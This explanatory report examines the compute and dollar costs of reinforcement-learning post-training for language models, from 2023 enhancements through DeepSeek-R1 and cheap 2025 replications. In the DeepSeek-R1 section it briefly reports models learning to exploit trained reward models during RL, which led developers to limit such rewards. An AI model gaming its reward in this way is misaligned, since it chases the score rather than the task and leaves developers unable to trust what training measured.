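# Will growing reinforcement-learning compute make post-training enhancement expensive?

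## What post-training is and how its cost is counted

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting network continues text well, but it follows instructions badly and often fails at problems it would solve given several tries. Post-training makes it useful and, increasingly, more capable. Until 2025, post-training cost a small fraction as much as pretraining, so anyone with the weights (parameters) of a strong pretrained model already had the expensive part.

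A less-resourced actor, as used here, is a group that holds strong weights but has far less money and compute than a frontier lab. Can such a group still obtain strong capability cheaply? The leading labs now put very large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, one form of post-training. Lambert (2026), who has built several open post-training recipes, argued in the Cornell talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved with a lot of funding. Meanwhile, small teams still improve open models for a few thousand dollars. Both can be true, partly because people often count different things when they quote a "cost of training".

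### The vocabulary

Base weights are the parameters as pretraining leaves them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer has already post-trained it. Alibaba publishes Qwen3 models both as base weights and as post-trained chat weights. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the Qwen3 base weights from the chat weights and added the difference to its own Cantonese version of the base model, which made that model follow instructions without further training.

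Most improvements take training, and a post-training enhancement is any training after pretraining that raises a model's capability. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Either people or a stronger model can write the answers. When a stronger model writes them, SFT is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs or token probabilities of a "teacher". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 40,000 mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

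In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts and needs no example answers. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to the reward each rollout earns. For early chat models, a second model trained on human preferences assigned the rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can often assign them by comparing a number with the known answer or running a set of tests. Such rewards are called verifiable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the practical reason for preferring them: a trained reward model makes errors, which can overwhelm the training signal.

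An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the check that scores the result. Agentic RL is RL on tasks that take many steps of tool use, such as repairing a code repository.

Studies in this literature often report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. In the Berkeley study, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 73% of the problems in the MATH500 test at the first attempt and 97.8% of them at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a test like that, much of RL's task is to turn occasional successes into regular ones.

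### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the developer draws 512 mathematics problems, as the Berkeley group did at every step. The current model writes 16 answers to each, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ. A program marks each answer 1 or 0. Then comes the part that does the teaching, for which the Berkeley group used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

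advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The trainer then copies the new weights to the machines that generate text, and the next step starts from a slightly different model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the procedure, singles out this copying step because if the generating machines hold stale weights, the data no longer come from the model in training.

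If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group degenerate. The group uses its full share of computing but contributes nothing to the update, so choosing problems that are too easy or too hard wastes money.

GRPO uses less compute than PPO, an older method that trains an additional network, called a critic, to estimate advantages. *Jet-RL* (2026) counts four models in a standard PPO pipeline: the model being trained, the critic, a reward model and a reference copy. The last three must each process every answer. GRPO needs no critic, and an automatic check can replace the reward model.

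The data remains expensive. An SFT dataset can be used for several passes, whereas standard RL systems typically discard their rollouts after the round of updates that uses them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). Because the updates change the model, it has to generate new answers for the next round.

### The parts of the bill

Gholipour and colleagues divide the running time of a step into generating the rollouts, scoring them, updating the weights and sending the new weights back. The total running time also depends on the number of steps, and a trick that shortens each step may require more of them. They therefore define efficiency as the cost of reaching a given quality, which is the right measure for anyone on a budget.

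Generating rollouts is usually the largest cost. Earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect put it at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of step time; their own tests gave 49% for shorter answers and 58% for longer ones. This is because of the hardware. To produce each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far, as Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Fetching the weights takes the same time whether the chips are extending one answer or hundreds at once. By his reckoning, generating answers one at a time can be a thousand times less economical than generating them in batches. Batching helps less than hoped in RL, because answers differ in length and a synchronous system has to wait for the longest. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 15 to 20 minutes for a single rollout stage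 with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Updating the weights is the more familiar kind of work, and chips do it more efficiently. Scoring ranges from almost free to very expensive. Checking a number takes almost no compute, but code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a bad program can do no harm. When no program can judge the answer, developers use another language model as the grader, which takes up a substantial share of the GPUs. One test in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter model in training with a 30-billion-parameter grader. Lambert adds the cost of monitoring models' reasoning, which small-scale papers rarely include. OpenAI put this overhead for its own models at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Long tasks that use tools raise several of these costs at once.

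The tasks themselves are another possible cost. The Berkeley group took 48,000 mathematics problems from an existing collection and paid nobody to write them. But Cantonese had no stock of native reasoning examples, and the Cantonese team could not simply translate tasks whose checks depend on how a language is written.

Their published figures are for a small team and are given in GPU-hours (one graphics processor in use for one hour). For their 8-billion-parameter model, SFT took 47 GPU-hours and RL took 441. For the 30-billion-parameter model, SFT took 107 and RL took 1,256. RL thus took about nine to twelve times as many GPU-hours as SFT, though the team could afford both.

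Staff costs should be counted too. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI, a research organization, took from stock-market filings. Its competitor Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in half a year. At companies of that size, staff add roughly a third to two-fifths to the compute bill. A university group may well spend more on staff than on compute, although the price it quotes for a model hardly ever includes salaries.

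### Pricing a small run

The cost of the Berkeley run can be worked out by hand. The run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, for a total of 1,638,400 answers, or rollouts. The group capped each answer at 16,384 tokens, so the model wrote at most 26.8 billion tokens.

Compute is often counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6. For 14 billion parameters and 26.8 billion tokens, that gives at most 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generation and 2.3 × 10²¹ for the updates, or about 3 × 10²¹ together. The estimate leaves out the compute for processing the problem texts and for attention to earlier tokens, but both are probably small compared with the overestimate from assuming that every answer hits the cap.

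To turn FLOP into GPU-hours one divides by what a chip really delivers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H800, whose peak equals that of Nvidia's H100, and multiply it by a utilization rate. For RL their main text assumes 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%, a discrepancy that shows how loosely anyone knows this number. The rental price also varies. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per H100-hour in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised rates. At $2.74, the upper bound of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP comes to:

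| Utilization | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (never reached) | 840 | $2,300 |
| 20% | 4,200 | $11,600 |
| 10% | 8,400 | $23,100 |
| 5% | 16,900 | $46,300 |
| 1% | 84,400 | $231,000 |

In the appendix of the Berkeley paper, Cheng and colleagues place 4,170 GPU-hours near the end of the 200-step range, so the run took roughly 4,200 GPU-hours. This matches the 20% row, but partly by luck. If the chips were H100s, 20% is the highest utilization the run can have reached, because it assumes that every answer was as long as allowed. If the answers averaged a quarter of the maximum length, utilization would be about 5%.

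A FLOP count is a poor guide to the price of RL because generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs in this example but commonly takes more than half of the wall-clock time.

At 4,200 GPU-hours, the run costs about $11,500 at the transaction price and $14,800 at the advertised median. A customer without a contract may pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour from October, which would bring the bill to $18,900. In the index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so the same run became almost 40% more expensive in five months. GPUs can also be hard to get. The Berkeley run would take under three days on 64 GPUs, but in March half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for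 that many were completely sold out.

In the same paper, an SFT run that imitated Qwen3-32B's solutions lasted 117 steps of 512 examples, or at most about a billion tokens and 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 1/36 of the RL bound, excluding the compute the teacher used to write the solutions. RL steps use more compute as training proceeds, because answers tend to get longer. Extending the RL runs from 200 steps to 350 (75% more) nearly doubled cumulative compute.

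### The final run and the first success

The costs above cover a single successful run. Developers first have to find out which learning rate, problems and reward work, and published costs generally exclude that search. For example, the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, excludes the work of finding out how to train it.

Denain and Wu estimated how large the omission can be. They divided what three companies spent on the final training runs of released models, including pretraining, by their total spending on research compute. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Total spending on research compute was therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu warn that the final runs' share of actual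 computation may differ from their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

A company behind the frontier ought to be able to skip some exploratory research by reading papers, training on a stronger model's outputs, or simply knowing that something is possible. Such companies should therefore spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax does. But Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are removed from the final runs. That figure understates the share, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Another essay from Epoch AI is skeptical of the idea that followers gain by copying, because rich labs read the academic literature too and researchers move in both directions between rich and poor institutions.

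Three companies are a small sample, and all of them were building whole models, which is harder than repeating a published recipe on downloaded weights. The extra cost may be far smaller for the easier job, but it is not zero. Cheng and colleagues started from two ready-made base models and still tried eight learning rates on the larger one during the further pretraining that preceded SFT and RL. At the higher rates, the model scored slightly below the base model they had started from.

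## From cheap add-ons to DeepSeek-R1, 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 most ways of improving a finished model were cheap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate the cost of more than a dozen techniques using results from other people's papers. Some of these techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, involved no training, so their use of the term "post-training enhancement" is broader than the one here.

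Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because five points on a mathematics exam may be worth much more or much less than five points on a trivia quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into pretraining compute, in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
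3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised that score as much as five times the pretraining compute would have.

Toolformer, a model of under 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or 262 million tokens in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1% of pretraining. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some 20 times as much. Measured in equivalent pretraining compute, the gain is therefore a factor of more than 20 on those tests and, by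 the same reasoning, more than 7 on question answering. On translation the tools made no real difference, so the gain is 1.

Most of the techniques scored above 5. Of the ten that required training, seven used less than 1% of pretraining compute. The one that used the most, about 10%, was fine-tuning on a large and carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text, and it also brought one of the larger gains in mathematics (more than 67). Davidson and colleagues noted that enhancements with higher gains tended to need more compute, either in training or each time someone used the model. One method, which had a second model choose the best of 100 candidate solutions, took 0.05% of the training compute but needed about 200 times as much compute for each answer.

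These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, many of their gains are only lower bounds, and they left out labor. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence that a model's other abilities improved, whereas more pretraining tends to improve nearly all of them. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* later tried to extrapolate from such estimates, but concluded that the existing data were insufficient and listed problems with the compute-equivalent gain among its own serious limitations.

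The cost estimates are more reliable than the estimates of gains because they rest mostly on counting tokens. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organizations could pay. An enhancement costing 1% of that would take $500,000, and one costing 0.01% would take $5,000. They concluded that a wide range of actors could extend the capabilities of frontier models, perhaps in ways the original developer had not foreseen. They therefore suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by adopting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for enhancements others might add later. The argument assumes that outsiders can access the model and that good enhancements will continue to cost 1% or less of the original training compute.

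### Reasoning as a new use for compute

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it to do this well, first on examples of reasoning and then with RL. Reasoning training is more open-ended than teaching a model to use a calculator, because a developer can keep supplying harder problems with checkable answers and let the model practice for longer. OpenAI soon scaled up this training. RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

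Epoch AI later estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the first round of reasoning training. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, it would have needed about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Two mathematics tests gave gains of the same order, as did a comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, though the estimates from that comparison ranged from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to training compute.

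A tenfold gain is no bigger than several of those from 2023, but this one applied to a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI looked at every benchmark for which it had scores from comparable models with and without reasoning, and only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Mathematics and programming benefited most and creative writing much less, probably because a program can check the solution to a mathematics or programming problem but not the quality of a story.

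Part of the gain also comes from longer answers, which raise the cost of every use. Based on the Claude models, Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contribute roughly equally, which would be about threefold each for a tenfold total gain. Its researchers call all of this highly uncertain, and they had to guess which base model o1 was built on. Outsiders knew even less in late 2024, when it was clear that RL on reasoning worked but not how it was done or what it cost.

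### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its recipe for training R1 in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September. The longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes supplementary details on data and cost.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It first trained this model with RL, using GRPO and no prior SFT, and called the result R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for about 5.3 million answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models for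 reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large RL runs.

R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work although nobody had given it examples of doing so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions.

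DeepSeek went back to the base model and built R1 in four further stages.

**SFT on seed examples.** The team collected a few thousand worked examples, mostly by sampling answers from R1-Zero, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up. Human annotators rewrote some into a more natural style and checked the results.

The reasoning RL stage repeated the R1-Zero procedure with an added reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable.

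The improved model answered each problem in a large set several times, and the team kept only the correct answers, about 600,000. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general work, then trained the base model afresh on the combined set with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them.

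DeepSeek's intermediate models, labeled Dev1 to Dev3, allow a comparison of the stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge the quality of general answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on seed examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
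| Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on filtered outputs | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The other four stages added two points on AIME, and the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). Those stages mostly made the model a usable assistant. Someone who wanted only raw problem-solving and could tolerate messy output could have stopped after the first run.

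R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1 in mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on AIME) and scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek released the weights, along with smaller models it had trained on the 800,000 examples.

### What the $294,000 covers

The cost figure came late. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the January paper had no estimate for R1, so the investors who sold technology shares that month were reacting to DeepSeek's more general claims of low cost. The supplement published in September gives this breakdown, at an assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H800, the chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

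| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

At $2.74, the transaction price for an H100-hour in October 2026, the same hours would cost about $403,000.

The largest cost that the $294,000 leaves out is that of the base model, V3. Willison's blog post *DeepSeek v3*, written at the model's release, quotes 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours and $5,576,000, which is again $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million. DeepSeek may have spent far more than that on V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

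DeepSeek also prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. The table leaves out these experiments, salaries and the annotators' pay. It also leaves out the contribution of other models, which is easier to miss. DeepSeek used the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 to edit the seed examples, judge some of the answers and supply part of the general data. That chat model had learned some of its reasoning from an earlier member of the R1 series, so DeepSeek had already paid for another reasoning model before the one it priced. Epoch AI describes that earlier model as built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5.

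The RL compute was small relative to pretraining, but no longer negligible. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. All 147,000 GPU-hours equal 5.3% of the total Willison quotes for V3. The typical enhancement of 2023 had used less than 1% of pretraining compute.

The share is smaller when counted in FLOP. If every one of R1-Zero's answers had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. The usual rule of thumb, applied to the active parameters, then gives 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, including 2 FLOP per parameter and token for the reference copy of the model that DeepSeek used here. That is 2.4% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. Both FLOP figures ignore attention to earlier tokens, and real answers were surely shorter than the maximum. One would expect the gap between 2.4% and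 3.75% if chips do less useful work per hour in RL than in pretraining.

### Why R1 supported both readings

People who thought post-training would stay cheap could point out that DeepSeek had matched a leading American reasoning model for less than $300,000 beyond the cost of pretraining. The reasoning part of the RL used about 80,000 questions, all with answers that could be checked automatically. Guo and colleagues concluded that the key requirements were hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL, rather than large-scale human annotation. DeepSeek had also published the method and the base weights, so a second team would not need to rediscover any of this.

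A run like R1-Zero's would still need a cluster. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours. At $2.74 per chip per hour, that many chips cost roughly $1,400 an hour, so a mistake that wastes a day costs about $34,000. A start-up or well-funded laboratory can afford that, but a typical university group would struggle to.

DeepSeek's own explanation for the success of RL supports the opposite reading, which emphasizes the base model. DeepSeek says V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce. Some of the web pages in its pretraining data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose.

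This matters because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of 16 answers that are all wrong. V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME before RL. A model with that chance of solving a given problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time. For a model with a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, so most of its compute would go to groups it can't learn from. Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but the weaker model would clearly need easier problems, many more attempts or worked examples to start learning.

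For an actor who already holds strong weights, the lower cost figure is the relevant one, since somebody else has paid for the pretraining. But the weights do have to be strong, and the $294,000 improved the model's mathematics much more than its software engineering. Between the chat version of V3 and R1, the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real code, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

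## Cheap copies of reasoning training on open models, 2025

In the first three months of 2025, university groups and companies published a series of attempts to reproduce o1-style reasoning in open-weight models. The cheapest cost about $19 in computing. Some teams trained a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, while others repeated the reinforcement learning (RL) itself, though press coverage tended to group the two approaches together. Imitation benefits from RL that the stronger model's developer has already paid for, so its cost shows little about the cost of RL.

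### Imitating a stronger model

The title of NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), from a Berkeley lab, advertises a way to train your own o1-preview (the early version of o1) "within $450". The team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples, most of them written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model also from Alibaba. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s, according to the model card, NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*. At $450, that is just under $3 for each of the 152 GPU-hours. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, and from 9.8% to 17.9% on the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

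A few weeks later, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training to 7 GPU-hours. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 examples from the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $19 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the model scored 50.0% on AIME. Its score rose to 56.7% when, during use, software replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

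Muennighoff and colleagues graded the 1,000 teacher answers automatically and found only 53.6% correct. They had deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to work through problems rather than learn a set of solutions.

The $19 covers only the final fine-tuning, not generating the 59,000 teacher answers or grading two models' attempts at the questions. The filtering was worth the cost, since training on a random 1,000 examples from the cleaned pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, but took 394 GPU-hours.

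*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used still fewer examples, 817, and reached 57.1% from the same starting weights, but selecting the examples took far more work. The team began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small model could solve, and then kept only the ones on which R1 and other strong reasoning models often failed. Solutions came from people and from several models, including R1, and all the authors helped examine them. The paper's headline gain of 40.5 points, an average over ten tests, is measured against the same model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from another collection, which had made the model much worse. Against the original model, the average gain was 22.9 points, which is still large.

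More data and a better teacher did help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on its 800,000 examples and got 72.6% on AIME. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, records that the s1 team later replaced the Gemini reasoning with R1's. The team, Muennighoff and colleagues, describes the resulting model as better.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

TinyZero was the most famous of the cheap copies and also the narrowest. Jiayi Pan, a Berkeley PhD student, and his colleagues applied RL to a 3-billion-parameter base model on two arithmetic tasks: multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The project page for *TinyZero* lists a cost of under $30 and reports that the model learned to search for answers and check them. In multiplication, it learned to split a product into easier parts, according to Tom's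 Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. The project showed that R1-Zero's method works on a small scale. Pan claimed that the team had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game", but The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that they claimed to have replicated R1.

Two other groups tried the method with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. DeepSeek had set the baseline by running R1-Zero's procedure on Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47% on AIME.

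Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, first tried plain GRPO on the same base weights and got stuck at 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. One problem was clipping, a rule in GRPO and PPO that limits how far an update can shift a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that the model chooses 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. Common tokens then crowd out rare ones, the model's answers to a problem become nearly identical, and it stops finding new approaches. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%. They also discarded every group of answers that was all correct or all incorrect, and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed groups. This second change, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%. The remaining fixes dealt with long answers, for instance by not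 penalizing sound reasoning merely because it ran past the length limit.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached 48.1% without most of this, using ordinary PPO with a critic, about 129,000 problems, and a reward that checked only the final answer. The training also helped outside mathematics, raising the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55.1% to 74.4%. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 69.2%.

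Neither group published a price, but the Berkeley run on Qwen3-14B, estimated earlier at about 4,200 GPU-hours for 1.64 million answers, gives a rough guide. Hu and colleagues ran 1,200 steps of 128 problems with 64 answers each, for a total of 9.8 million answers. That is six times Berkeley's total and almost twice R1-Zero's, on a model 2.3 times the size of Berkeley's. If answer length and chip utilization were similar, the run took about 58,000 GPU-hours, or $158,000, excluding the critic.

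The number of rounds for DAPO has to be inferred. Hu and colleagues put their 1,200 updates at a tenth of DeepSeek's, and Yu and colleagues put DAPO's at half of DeepSeek's, which implies around 6,000. At 16 updates per round, that is about 375 rounds, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem. The same scaling gives 18,000 GPU-hours, or about $50,000, excluding discarded answers. Either estimate could easily be off by a factor of three.

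| Model | Starting weights | Training data | Compute cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | | | | |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples, mostly from QwQ | $450 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from Gemini | $19 | 56.7% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 examples, from R1 and others | probably close to s1's | 57.1% |
| **RL proper** | | | | |
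| TinyZero | a 3B base model | Countdown and multiplication | under $30 | none |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B base | 129,000 problems | roughly $158,000 (estimate) | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | 17,000 problems | roughly $50,000 (estimate) | 50% |

So RL proper cost perhaps a hundred to several thousand times as much as imitation, and did no better on this test. The comparison slightly overstates imitation's advantage, because all three imitation models started from Instruct weights that Alibaba had already post-trained. The two large RL experiments were DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua. Neither group is a less-resourced actor in the sense used here, although both published their code and data.

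DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project of early 2025, belongs in neither half of the table. Its team used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they claimed surpassed o1-preview, but they started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. When Hu and colleagues ran their own RL recipe on a plain base model of that size, it reached 3.5% on AIME. The recipes differ in other ways, but distillation probably accounts for most of the gap.

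None of these models matched the leading models of the time. R1 scored more than 20 points higher than the best of them on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, compared with 59.6% for s1 and 55.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The teams mainly tested mathematics, science questions and short programming problems, and none of those in the table showed a gain on agent tasks that take many steps.

### How much of the gain was real

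AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its score on a single pass would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead of 1.1 points over DeepSeek's run is a third of a problem. Muennighoff and colleagues published intervals for some of their comparisons, and the interval for 1,000 versus 59,000 examples ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

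Even the starting model's score is uncertain. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it for the s1 paper, against 16.5% for Ye and colleagues and 16.7% on NovaSky's model card. Muennighoff and colleagues used the model's single most likely answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 answers generated with some randomness. That is one plausible reason for the gap, which is much larger than many of the improvements papers reported at the time. Averaging over many answers, as the DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero teams also did, removes much of the chance variation in the model's answers, but scores still depend on which 30 problems are on the exam.

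In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under one protocol. Changing only the random seed moved scores on small tests by several points, and many reported gains from RL on small distilled models shrank or vanished. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

Memorized test questions are another possible source of inflated scores. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, months after the AIME 2024 problems had gone online. On the 2025 exam, which the base model cannot have seen, Open-Reasoner-Zero's score fell from 48.1% to 36.0% and QwQ-32B-Preview's from 50.0% to 33.5%, compared with the 2024 exam. The 2025 exam may also have been harder, and these scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

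In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with RL but gave rewards either at random or for wrong answers. Scores on a standard mathematics test still rose by much of what correct rewards achieved. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little or nothing from the same treatment. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so something else must have raised the scores. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which, as in the DAPO example, favors whatever the model already tends to do. Training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing out computer code, a habit that goes with correct answers.

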